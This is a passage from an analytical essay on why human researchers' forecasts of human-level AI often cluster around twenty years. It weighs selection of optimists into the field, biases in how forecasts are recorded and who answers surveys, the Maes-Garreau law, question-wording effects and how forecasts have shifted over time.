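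Converting machine work into researcher-years is difficult. Davidson estimated that one doubling of total researcher-years was equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of computation. He based this on OpenAI's finding that, over seven years, better methods had cut the computation needed for an image-recognition task by a factor of 44, while research effort had roughly doubled. But during that period, people came up with the ideas and used computers to run the experiments. If computers can also come up with ideas, more computation adds directly to research effort, and Davidson's conversion rate underestimates its contribution.

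Counting every AI system as a full researcher could instead overstate how fast research will progress. Torres cites Quanta's contrast between Alpöge, who guided Claude repeatedly over months, and OpenAI, which got most of its October results from a single prompt each. If the hardest problems still need a skilled person to direct the work, a shortage of such people could limit progress even when machine labour is plentiful.

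### The same number by two routes

With α = 1, the power law gives a probability of e^(−gR) that human-level AI is still more than R years away, which is the same distribution as in the position argument. So if a field doubles every ten years and a researcher in it says "ten years", nobody can tell from the number alone whether the researcher was thinking about the difficulty of the problem or their place in the field.

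At the growth rates measured for AI research, the position argument gives a median of two to eight years, while the power law with an α below 1 can give twenty. The power law is therefore the better candidate for explaining twenty-year forecasts, but since α could be almost anything, it would fit nearly any other constant horizon just as well. A test would be to ask forecasters how much a doubling of effort would raise the chance of success, and check whether their answers implied the horizons they gave.

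Someone who accepts the self-sampling assumption (SSA) might want to use both arguments. The SSA update adds g to the hazard rate, raising it from αg to (1 + α)g. With α = 1 and a ten-year doubling time, the median falls from ten years to five.

Halving the median may count the same consideration twice, depending on where α came from. A forecaster who knows nothing about the scale might start by giving every doubling of effort the same chance, which corresponds to α = 0. If total effort is proportional to the number of people who ever work in the field, the SSA update then raises α to 1. Anyone who reached α = 1 this way has already used the position argument, and halving the median would apply it again. A forecaster who estimated α from how long other hard problems lasted has not used the argument yet, so for them the only question is whether SSA is right.

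## Who enters the field and what they already believed

People who don't know how hard a problem is still have hunches about it, which affect whether they work on it. In the power-law model, someone with a high α thinks the next doubling of effort has a good chance of success, and so is more likely to choose a career in the field than someone with a low α. If the people who joined then agree that human-level AI is about twenty years away, their agreement partly reflects the belief that led them to join, and this would be true even if the field never grew.

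### The keenest fifth

Suppose 1,000 people could become AI researchers, and each has a horizon, the number of years until they expect AI. The horizons are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median is 50 years and the standard deviation of the natural logarithms is 1, so about two thirds of the horizons lie between 18 and 136 years. How keen these people are on the field depends on many things, such as pay and a liking for programming, but keenness has a correlation of 0.5 with expecting AI soon. The keenest 200 become AI researchers.

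On a bell curve, the top fifth are on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, their average log horizon is half that amount, or 0.7, below the whole group's. This is equivalent to dividing the horizon by e^0.7, or about 2. The entrants' horizons therefore centre on 25 years, even though they have no information that the other 800 lack.

In general, if the original median is M, the standard deviation of the logarithms is σ, the correlation is ρ and the entrants' average keenness is i standard deviations above the mean, the entrants' horizons centre on about

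M · e^(−ρσi).

With M at 50 years and σ at 1, this gives the following horizons in years:

| Who enters | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keenest half | 41 | 34 | 27 |
| The keenest fifth | 35 | 25 | 17 |
| The keenest twentieth | 30 | 18 | 11 |
| The keenest hundredth | 26 | 13 | 7 |

Even a weak correlation has a large effect if few people enter. But the entrants still disagree almost as much as everyone else. The standard deviation of their log horizons is 0.9, compared with 1 for the original 1,000. About 40% of the entrants expect AI within twenty years, compared with 18% of the original group, and about a fifth expect it to take more than fifty years. Wide disagreement among researchers is therefore not evidence that their field is free of this kind of selection.

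The model also implies that a field's forecasts become less extreme as it attracts a larger share of the people who might join. The pioneers should therefore have been the most optimistic, and the six earliest recorded forecasts suggest that they were. The 1972 poll of British and American computer scientists fits less well. The respondents worked in or near a small and unusual field, but their median forecast was fifty years. If they were the keenest fifth of a larger group, the median for that group would have been about a hundred years. Most computer scientists may have expected it to take that long, or selection may have been weaker than in the model.

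### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

The best-known evidence for this bias is a comparison of AGI researchers with other AI researchers. Both groups know the technology, but AGI researchers chose to work on AGI itself. AI Impacts found that in public statements made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. About 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher (Grace 2015, *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*).

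These results come from 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers, so the 85% is probably 11 people. AI Impacts also hadn't checked whether the AGI researchers had made their statements earlier, which would explain some of the difference in dates. The figures for people outside AI are even weaker because each group has only six people. The futurists had a median of 2030 and the "others" had a median of 2101, but AI Impacts uses 2062 for the "others" elsewhere on the same page.

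A little selection can produce a gap of 18 years. If the typical statement dates from about 2010, the two medians correspond to horizons of 23 and 41 years. If AGI researchers were the keenest 5% of AI researchers, the model would produce this gap with a correlation of only about 0.3 between keenness and expecting AI soon.

AI Impacts estimated this bias at "roughly decades". It added the two-decade gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers to the gap of several decades between AI researchers and everyone else, and treated both gaps as upper limits. Part of each gap comes from the people who stayed out, who are too pessimistic as a group. In the model, the forecasts of the 800 people who don't enter centre on about 60 years, which is 35 years longer than the entrants' forecasts. The entrants' optimism accounts for 25 of those 35 years, and the others' pessimism accounts for 10.

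The bias arises because the optimistic groups supply most of the forecasts. AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000, and 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at them. As AI Impacts points out, sorting people into groups doesn't bias the total by itself. If all 1,000 people in the model gave a forecast, the median would still be 50 years.

A larger sample shows a smaller gap. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give separate results for the four groups they surveyed in 2012 and 2013:

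| Group | Responses | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| People at two AGI conferences | 72 | 2040 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 | 2050 |

The AGI conference group's median forecast was 2040, ten years earlier than the most-cited authors' median. That gap is a little over half the gap in the public statements. The AGI group gave 42% of the responses, and the median for the whole survey was also 2040. Without that group, it would have been close to 2050.

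The AGI group also differed from the most-cited authors on other questions. Its median estimate was a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within thirty years of reaching human level, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors. When asked which approaches might contribute most, 46% of the AGI group included whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software), but none of the most-cited authors did. Differences this broad seem to reflect a general outlook that people brought with them more than special knowledge about dates.

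But the philosophers' and theorists' forecasts count against strong selection into AI as a whole. Most of them did no technical work on AI, and many criticized claims that progress would be easy, yet their median was two years earlier than the technical researchers'. They were not ordinary outsiders, since they had chosen to attend a conference about AI, but if selection were strong, we would still expect later dates from them.

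### Expertise and the planning fallacy

Besides selection, Grace gives two possible reasons why AGI researchers expect AI sooner. They may be right, because they are close enough to the work to see things that other people learn only later. They may also be committing the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Their forecasts deserve extra weight if expertise explains the gap, but less if selection or the planning fallacy does.

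She tried to tell these explanations apart by the spread of the forecasts. The planning fallacy might shorten every predicted wait by the same fraction. Selection would make AGI researchers' forecasts look like those of the more optimistic AI researchers. Expertise might narrow the range of forecasts, or rule out dates that only less informed people still took seriously. She found that all three would give similar curves and that all of them roughly fitted the data.

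The model shows why it was hopeless to try to distinguish selection from the planning fallacy with so few people. If the planning fallacy halved every horizon, the median would fall from 50 years to 25 and the standard deviation of the logarithms would stay at 1. Selecting the keenest fifth also gives a median of about 25 years, but lowers the standard deviation to 0.9. An 80% chance of detecting that difference in spread would require about 700 people in each group.

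Later surveys give some support to the idea that AGI researchers' shorter timelines came from expertise. If AGI researchers had seen something that others would learn later, the others should eventually have moved towards their dates. The median forecast in the large surveys of AI researchers did move from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, and selection alone gives no reason to expect that. However, people who joined a field because they were optimistic will also look well informed if the technology happens to advance quickly, so the change doesn't show that AGI researchers knew more.

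AI Impacts can't separate the explanations with its data, but it finds the case for selection convincing because it would be odd if optimism had no effect on who chose to work on AGI. That reasoning seems right, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. In 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still relied on AI Impacts when it warned that surveys may contain too many optimists.

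### A field full of newcomers

In a field that doubles every five years, half the members joined within the last five years, even if nobody leaves. If 5% of members leave each year, regardless of experience, that share rises to 61%. The beliefs people held before joining therefore matter more in a fast-growing field, because fewer members have had time to revise them.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, though some may have moved there from another area. A typical respondent had therefore started in about 2018 and had not worked in that area during a slump. Most respondents also thought that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area than in the first.

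More people enter the field after a success, when outsiders also expect AI sooner. Suppose a breakthrough cuts outsiders' median forecast from 50 years to 30 and raises the share who enter from a fifth to two fifths. Selection is then weaker because less keen people also enter, but the new entrants' median is still about 19 years, compared with 25 for earlier entrants. The new entrants soon make up half the field, so its median forecast would fall even if none of the older members changed their minds.

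Steady growth can also keep a field's median forecast the same number of years away, even if nobody postpones their date. Suppose everyone who joins expects AI 25 years after they join and never changes that date. If the field doubles every five years and nobody leaves, the median member joined five years ago and expects AI in 20 years. This remains true for as long as the growth continues. Only 1 in 32 members would have been there long enough to see their own date pass.

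The twenty-year figure depends on the values chosen for the model. The model also assumes that each new generation starts with the same horizon, but doesn't explain why outsiders would keep thinking that AI was fifty years away. It does make a testable prediction that people who have been in the field longer should have shorter horizons. For example, someone who joined fifteen years ago should now expect AI in ten years.

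### Whether seniority, employer or region predicts forecasts

The surveys don't support that prediction. Grace, Stewart and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field or number of citations on forecasts of human-level AI. With 1,714 answers to the main question, they could probably have detected a large effect. In the older collection of public statements, AI Impacts found a correlation of only −0.017 between a person's age and their forecast horizon. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey were older and more senior than the average academic, but they had the same median forecast as the members of the Greek association.

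Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, tested several characteristics together in a sample of 289 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2018. Years since a first degree, citations and working in a university did not significantly predict horizons, but the sample was too small to rule out differences that matter. University researchers' horizons were about 19% longer than those of the other researchers, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% shorter to 69% longer.

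Two opposite effects of experience might also cancel out. If people stick to a predicted date, their horizon (the time left until that date) shrinks each year, but learning how hard the work is lengthens it. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 49 people a question they had also answered in 2016, and the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. That would be an 11-year increase in the horizon over three years, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

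Where researchers studied seems to matter more than how long they have worked. In the 2023 survey, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest. Zhang and colleagues had found horizons nearly 40% shorter for this group than for people who studied in North America. (They give the figure as 49%, but this treats a difference in logarithms as a percentage.) They warn that none of their significant results would remain significant after correcting for the number of characteristics they tested. But the same difference appeared in the 2016 survey, so it is probably real. Researchers in both groups publish at the same conferences and can read the same papers, which suggests that some of the difference comes from beliefs or habits they had before they became researchers.

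The wording of the question mattered even more. In 2023, the combined forecast was 17 years when people were asked to name the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and 34 years when they were asked for probabilities at fixed numbers of years. This difference is as large as the effect of selecting the keenest fifth in the model.

None of this is evidence against selection at entry. Everyone in these surveys had already joined the field and published at a leading conference. If optimism helped draw both professors and new students into AI, both groups would be too optimistic, and comparing them would not reveal the bias. A direct test would be to ask students for forecasts before they chose a field, and then see who went into AI.

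### Believers in the laboratories

AI companies may select for optimism a second time when they recruit from the field. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviewees included seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who used to work at one, and nine academics. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to AI that could do AI research. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles.

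Some company researchers said that "deep believers" often left universities to join the companies. But the interviews also support other explanations. One former company researcher argued from expertise, saying that people inside the companies had watched progress overturn one objection after another. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. People might also adopt the views of those around them. Company leaders encouraged staff to discuss such scenarios, while one doctoral student said that raising them at a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

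The interviews can't show how much each of these contributes. Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviewers also asked how clear the path looked, not when AI would reach the end of it.

Larger studies have found less difference between insiders and outsiders. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared employees of AI companies with economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, and views varied much more within groups than between them. Early results from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also showed only small differences between computer scientists, people in industry, economists and policy experts.

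These results are weaker evidence against selection than they seem. In the model, the typical horizon of people who join the field is less than half that of people who stay out. Yet the difference between the two groups accounts for only 12% of the variation in log horizons, and disagreement within the groups accounts for the rest. A bias large enough to halve a forecast can therefore look small compared with ordinary disagreement between people. Karger and colleagues also asked mainly about the economy and about AI in 2030, and people who agree about 2030 can still disagree about human-level AI.

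### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Selection would bias forecasts further if researchers were confident because they thought all their colleagues agreed with them. They would be treating that agreement as evidence, even though it arose partly because the field attracted people who already thought alike.

A survey from early 2025 suggests that this doesn't usually happen. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad asked 67 people how likely it was that computers capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040. They then asked each person to guess the median answer in their own area of expertise.

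| Group | People | Average guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts greatly overestimated how sceptical their colleagues were, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the other groups, the guesses were either close to the truth or came from too few people to draw much of a conclusion.

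Caviola and Saad suggest several explanations. The AI experts may have thought they knew something their colleagues didn't, or people may avoid mentioning early dates at work because it could harm their reputation. The survey may also have attracted people who expected digital minds early. In that case, the guesses could have been roughly right about AI experts in general but wrong about those who took part. One participant expected this self-selection to raise the answers of digital-minds researchers.

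The question was about conscious machines, so the result may not carry over to human-level AI. In the 2023 survey, which covered human-level AI, 44% of researchers thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when it would arrive, 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Most researchers therefore don't seem to believe the whole field agrees with them. But if they learned their colleagues were more optimistic than they had thought, they might become more confident, and some of that increase would come from selection into the field.

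### Selection towards later dates

When optimists move to a new area, the people who stay are more sceptical on average. A survey of an older subfield, or of AI researchers outside AGI, could therefore give dates that are too late.

Müller and Bostrom describe a survey taken at a 2006 conference, fifty years after the meeting that gave AI its name. The audience included many prominent researchers and all the surviving participants of the original meeting. When the organisers asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of the 123 people who answered said more than fifty years, another 41% said never, and only 7% said within 25 years. "Every aspect" is a demanding goal, which may explain some of the pessimism, but few of these people expected AI to succeed soon, even though they had chosen the field.

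People who expect human-level AI to take a long time may also be more likely to stay in universities. Someone who thinks it is five years away has little reason to spend those years on a doctorate and good reason to join a company trying to build it. One professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism was "a cultural thing in academia", where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Surveys that find respondents through published papers could therefore miss some of the people with the shortest timelines, particularly if companies publish less of their work.

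Researchers may also be reluctant to predict that machines will replace them. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last to be fully automatable. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). The survey had just asked about AI researchers, which may have put computing in their minds. Respondents also know the difficulties of their own work better than those of other people's, which could explain their answers without pride or fear. Still, they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, and it took about three.

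People who leave the field could shift its forecasts in either direction. If researchers leave because they become sceptical, those who remain will be more optimistic, but if optimists leave because success didn't come when they expected, the field will become more sceptical. The four former company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had mixed views about the path to AI that can do AI research. Four people are too few to tell whether any doubts led them to leave or came afterwards.

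## Which forecasts are recorded, and why people say twenty

A list of public forecasts can give dates that are too early even if researchers as a group are unbiased, because people announce only some of what they believe and collectors leave out some of those announcements.

### What people say in public

People are more likely to state a belief when they think others don't share it. AI Impacts points out that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", which probably doesn't reflect what most people think. A researcher who expects human-level AI at about the same time as everyone else has little reason to write a book about it. Very early and very late forecasts are therefore both more likely to be recorded than those in between, which doesn't necessarily make the recorded dates earlier or later overall.

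Other selection effects favour only early dates. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to warn people than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer books with the earlier date because they are more alarming.

At least one pressure works in the other direction. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (Grace, 2014) cites the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who thought researchers were wary of the field's failed predictions and tried hard to stay respectable. If they keep quiet about early dates they privately believe in, the public forecasts will be later than what researchers believe. Nobody has measured how often that happens.

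### What collectors write down

Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to hold a conversation like a human's. The MIRI collection listed this as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor, although both had committed themselves to the same date. Kapor's position, "no AI by 2029", looks more like a refusal to make a prediction.

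The same collection had several entries of exactly 70 years. They came from a group of people who had apparently been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The collectors recorded only those who answered "within 70 years", and used the 70 years in the question as each person's prediction.

A different cut-off would have produced a different cluster. Suppose 1,000 people have horizons with a median of 50 years and the same spread as in the model of who enters the field. Asking them about a 70-year cut-off and recording only the positive answers would produce about 630 forecasts of 70 years. A 20-year cut-off would produce about 180 forecasts of 20 years. Journalists who often ask "Will we have this in twenty years?" could create a cluster at twenty even if nobody had that date in mind.

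Collectors can correct this mistake when they have both kinds of answer, but sometimes nobody ever gives the negative ones. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five leave it out because it isn't part of their story. If the first five name their decades, the median recorded forecast is in the 2020s, although the median belief of all ten is about 2050.

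People who think AI is impossible also tend to be missing from the record. In *AI Timeline Predictions: Are We Getting Better?*, Stuart Armstrong notes that the collection has no forecasts from before the 1990s with horizons of more than fifty years. Many early sceptics said that machines would never think, so he had no date to plot for them. This makes the early field look more optimistic than it was. The 1972 survey gave sceptics a way to answer, and "more than fifty years" was the most common choice.

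Surveys can also omit such answers. Müller and Bostrom let people answer "never" but left those answers out of their averages. Only 4% of respondents said the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50%, so omitting them hardly affected the median for that question, but 16.5% said it would never reach 90%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues kept these answers by recording "never" as 100 million years.

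### A bias of less than a decade

Most of these problems should be smaller in surveys, where people need no special reason to answer and are usually anonymous. AI Impacts therefore estimated the bias by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people, and concluded that the bias makes the median public forecast too early by less than a decade.

That estimate is rough. The average gap across the seven comparisons in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is about six years if the three surveys that fell within the expected range count as showing no difference. One set of interviews also appears on both sides of the comparison, which would make the gap look smaller.

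AI Impacts cleaned the list, cutting it from 95 entries to 65. The average date moved from 2040 to 2046, but the median stayed at 2030. Detectable recording mistakes therefore don't explain why the typical forecast was early, though cleaning can't add forecasts that nobody made in public.

A bias of less than ten years is small compared with the fifty-year disagreements between forecasters, but it could be almost half the horizon of a twenty-year forecast.

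### Who answers surveys

Surveys have a similar problem, because people who find the question silly may not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

Overall, 31% of the people invited replied, but the rate varied from 65% at the AGI conferences to 10% in the Greek AI association. The AGI group's rate was high enough to limit how far the missing answers could have moved the median. Even if all 39 people who didn't reply had given later dates than everyone who did, the median for the whole group would have been at about the 78th percentile of the answers received. In the other three groups fewer than half replied, so the missing answers could in principle have put the median anywhere.

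To find out what people who hadn't responded thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by personal email to respond. One of the 11 from the conference on the philosophy and theory of AI replied, as did two of the 17 from the list of most-cited AI authors. The two cited authors gave an average date of 2025 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, 25 years before their group's median. The person from the conference gave a date later than that group's median, either 2083 or 2103 (the two published comparisons for this reply don't agree).

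Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that people who didn't respond expected AI later, but they warned that the sample was very small. A larger problem is that 25 of the 28 non-respondents they emailed personally still didn't answer. People who reply after a personal email probably differ from people like Dreyfus, who objected to the whole exercise, so the check mostly missed the group it was meant to examine.

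The 2023 survey had a lower response rate, 15% of about 18,500 working email addresses, but its organisers did more to prevent and detect bias. They described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for taking part, after a trial in which payment clearly raised the response rate. They then used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't.

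People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The difference for Asia affects the forecast dates most, because researchers who took their first degree there expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others. Giving them their proper weight would move the combined forecast earlier by less than a year.

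Few respondents seemed to have a special interest in the subject, since only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. However, another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything.

These checks make a large bias less likely, but they compare people's jobs, locations and careers, not their beliefs. A sceptic who ignores the survey invitation can have the same employer and citation count as an enthusiast who responds. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for their 2019 survey, which had a 20% response rate, and found nothing that worried them, but their comparison has the same limitation.

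### Just in time to live forever

None of this explains why so many forecasts are for about twenty years ahead. One suggestion is that people predict that the technology they hope for will arrive just before they expect to die.

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to become immortal by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted this, and compared their dates with the years they would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks says the two matched for everyone, but Maes didn't keep the data.

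Kevin Kelly turned Maes's observation, and a similar one by the journalist Joel Garreau, into the Maes-Garreau law, which he described in *The Maes-Garreau Point* on The Technium. The law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly's own chart of superhuman AI forecasts supports this only weakly, because about half of the dates fell within the forecaster's lifetime even though he assumed that everyone would live to 100.

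Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. An earlier version of the analysis, in Armstrong's post, used one forecast per person and found 6 out of 37. In the same data, eight forecasts fell within five years of a point ten years before expected death, so forecasts did not cluster specifically around the end of life.

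Kaj Sotala also tested Kelly's weaker version, assuming that people live to eighty. Of 65 forecasts, 31 fell within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 did not. This count is slightly biased against the law, because Sotala included forecasters of unknown age only if they would obviously be dead by the date they gave. But a count that supported the law would not have meant much, because anyone under sixty who says "twenty years" expects to see AI before turning eighty, whatever their reason.

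Comparing forecasters by age is a better test. If people chose dates near the end of their lives, older forecasters would have much shorter horizons than younger ones. But the correlation between age and horizon was −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI, though some other effect could be hiding it. A few forecasts of several centuries could do that, since extreme values strongly affect a correlation.

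Maes may still have been right about the people she studied. Copying a person's mind into a computer might save them from death, while human-level AI would not directly prevent death. Wishful thinking could also affect AI forecasts in ways unrelated to age. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

### Near enough to matter, too far to check

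Nick Bostrom offers a different explanation in *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in Carrigan's *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change* (2023). Twenty years is near enough to get people's attention, but far enough away that several breakthroughs nobody can yet describe might happen by then. Shorter forecasts are harder to defend, because a technology that will change the world within fifteen years probably already exists as a laboratory prototype. Twenty years may also be about how long a typical forecaster has left to work, which limits the damage to their reputation if they are wrong.

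The part about careers is the easiest to test, and it fits the evidence poorly. A researcher of sixty could safely say "ten years", while one of thirty would need to say "thirty-five". Older forecasters should therefore give shorter horizons, as the Maes-Garreau law also predicts. The same near-zero correlation between age and horizon counts against both. The 2023 survey found that time in the field had no significant effect on forecasts, but this is weaker evidence because the answers were anonymous, so nobody's reputation was at risk.

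Armstrong suggested that forecasters might not need to wait for retirement, since people forget predictions long before then. This version doesn't depend on age, so the correlation isn't evidence against it, but it doesn't explain why forgetting would take twenty years rather than ten. In the discussion of Grace's post, one commenter compared AI forecasters with economists, who also want to attract attention without looking foolish. The commenter had never seen an explicit economic forecast for more than ten years ahead, and thought several wrong predictions rarely did an economist's career much harm. If the same incentives produce five-year forecasts in economics and twenty-year forecasts in AI, those incentives alone can't explain the twenty-year figure.

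Bostrom's point about prototypes seems more promising. It implies that people will stop saying "twenty years" once they can see something that looks like an early version of the technology. Company leaders now give dates only a few years away, when they will almost certainly still be working. This fits Bostrom's point and is hard to explain if forecasters mainly want to avoid being checked. But this evidence is indirect, and no study seems to have tested the explanation by asking the same people for public and private forecasts.

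### Asking for a year or for a probability

In 2023 Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by randomly splitting their respondents into two halves. They asked one half how many years it would take for human-level AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half how likely it was to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Because the split was random, the difference in the answers must come almost entirely from the wording.

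| Survey | Horizon when asked for years | Horizon when asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29 years | 46 years |
| 2023 | 17 years | 34 years |

The 2022 figures come from *2022 AI Expert Survey Results*. The gap was 17 years both times, even though all the forecasts became much shorter between the two surveys. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019, when horizons were about 43% shorter for people who had to name years. (They give 57%, again treating a difference in logarithms as a percentage.)

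Nobody knows why this happens. Perhaps asking when the chance will reach 90% leads people to assume that it will, while asking for the chance in twenty years leaves more room for doubt. The published 2023 forecast of 2047, a horizon of 24 years, combines the answers of two groups, and neither group's own forecast was close to it. The published year would have been 2040 if the survey had used only the first wording, and 2057 if it had used only the second.

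Forecasts change when the question is asked differently. Grace and colleagues also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Their answers imply that, at a constant rate of progress, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier asked a small number of researchers a similar question about the previous twenty years, and their answers implied a wait of about 200 years. Hanson's respondents answered before the recent boom, so some of the difference probably reflects real progress.

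People who make public forecasts nearly always name a year, so their dates are more comparable with the 17-year answer than with the 34-year one. Public forecasts will seem too early compared with the combined survey forecast partly because of the question's wording, even if people who expect AI soon are no more likely to speak up.

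## Whether forecasts follow the evidence and how accurate they have been

If a change of wording can move researchers' forecasts by seventeen years, those forecasts may depend little on what the researchers know about AI. One way to test this is to check whether forecasts change when the evidence does and how accurate past forecasts have been.

### What each explanation would lead us to expect

The five explanations for twenty-year horizons have different implications:

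| If horizons mainly reflect | After an important result | Between fields | Between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence | People who know of it change their dates | Horizons depend on the state of each problem | Insiders are more accurate, and others move towards them |
| The forecaster's position in a growing field | No change unless growth changes | Horizons match the doubling time | People in the same field roughly agree |
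| Ignorance of the difficulty | Little change | Horizons are proportional to the doubling time | People differ according to their α |
| Who enters the field | Little change among existing members | Horizons are shorter where only the keenest enter | Insiders stay more optimistic by about the same amount |
| What people publish and collectors record | Little change in private beliefs | Horizons depend on what attracts attention | Public forecasts stay earlier than survey answers |

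Forecasters who use evidence well can't predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to choose an earlier date next year, they should choose it now. A year without human-level AI is only weak evidence for a later date. Suppose a forecaster with a median of 2062 gives human-level AI a 2% chance of arriving in the next three years and about a 1.5% chance of arriving in each year around 2062. If it doesn't arrive in those three years, the median moves later by only about eight months. Larger revisions need other evidence, and a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that forecasters react too little each time.

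### The same researchers three years later

Most surveys sample different people each time, so a change in the answers may only reflect who replied. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in 2019 by recontacting the 352 people who had answered Katja Grace's 2016 survey. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the combined forecast for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076.

Keeping the same horizon would have moved the date only to 2065. The group is too small to rule out chance, but its forecasts show no sign of researchers moving their dates earlier.

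Zhang and colleagues also surveyed new people in 2019, whose combined forecast was 2060, compared with 2058 in 2016 when calculated the same way. The new group was given an easier goal, which required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 2016 goal required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An easier goal should have an earlier date, so the later date is also weak evidence that researchers had become slightly more pessimistic.

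But they had become more optimistic about some tasks. Their forecast for when an AI-written novel would make the *New York Times* bestseller list moved from 2059 to 2034, which Zhang and colleagues think may reflect progress in language models. Researchers therefore seem to have noticed the progress but not taken it as a reason to expect human-level AI sooner.

### Milestone dates moved half as fast as the calendar

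Grace's 2016 survey also asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. She repeated the questions in 2022, mostly with new people. The writer Scott Alexander compared the two sets of dates in *Through a Glass Darkly*. If respondents in 2022 had placed each milestone as many years away as respondents in 2016 did, every date would have moved six years later. The median change was three years.

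That matches the model with a known upper limit on difficulty, in which the median moves half a year later each year. The result would be the same if some people kept predicting the same date and others kept predicting the same number of years away, so the figure can't show how anyone reasoned. It does show that the typical milestone forecast was only partly a habit of naming the same number of years.

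A few forecasts moved much earlier. In 2016, researchers' median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. Habit can't explain a 29-year shift, and later events showed that researchers were right to move the date earlier.

But many researchers didn't know what AI could already do. An AI system beat leading poker players in 2019, and the judges Alexander relied on agreed that this met the poker milestone, yet the median forecast in the 2022 survey was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already achieved, and so taken the question to mean something harder. To check this, Alexander looked at five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey. The median forecasts for those ranged from four to ten years. Both results suggest that researchers' forecasts can lag behind the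 evidence because researchers haven't followed progress outside their own specialty.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, how much AI would affect society by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

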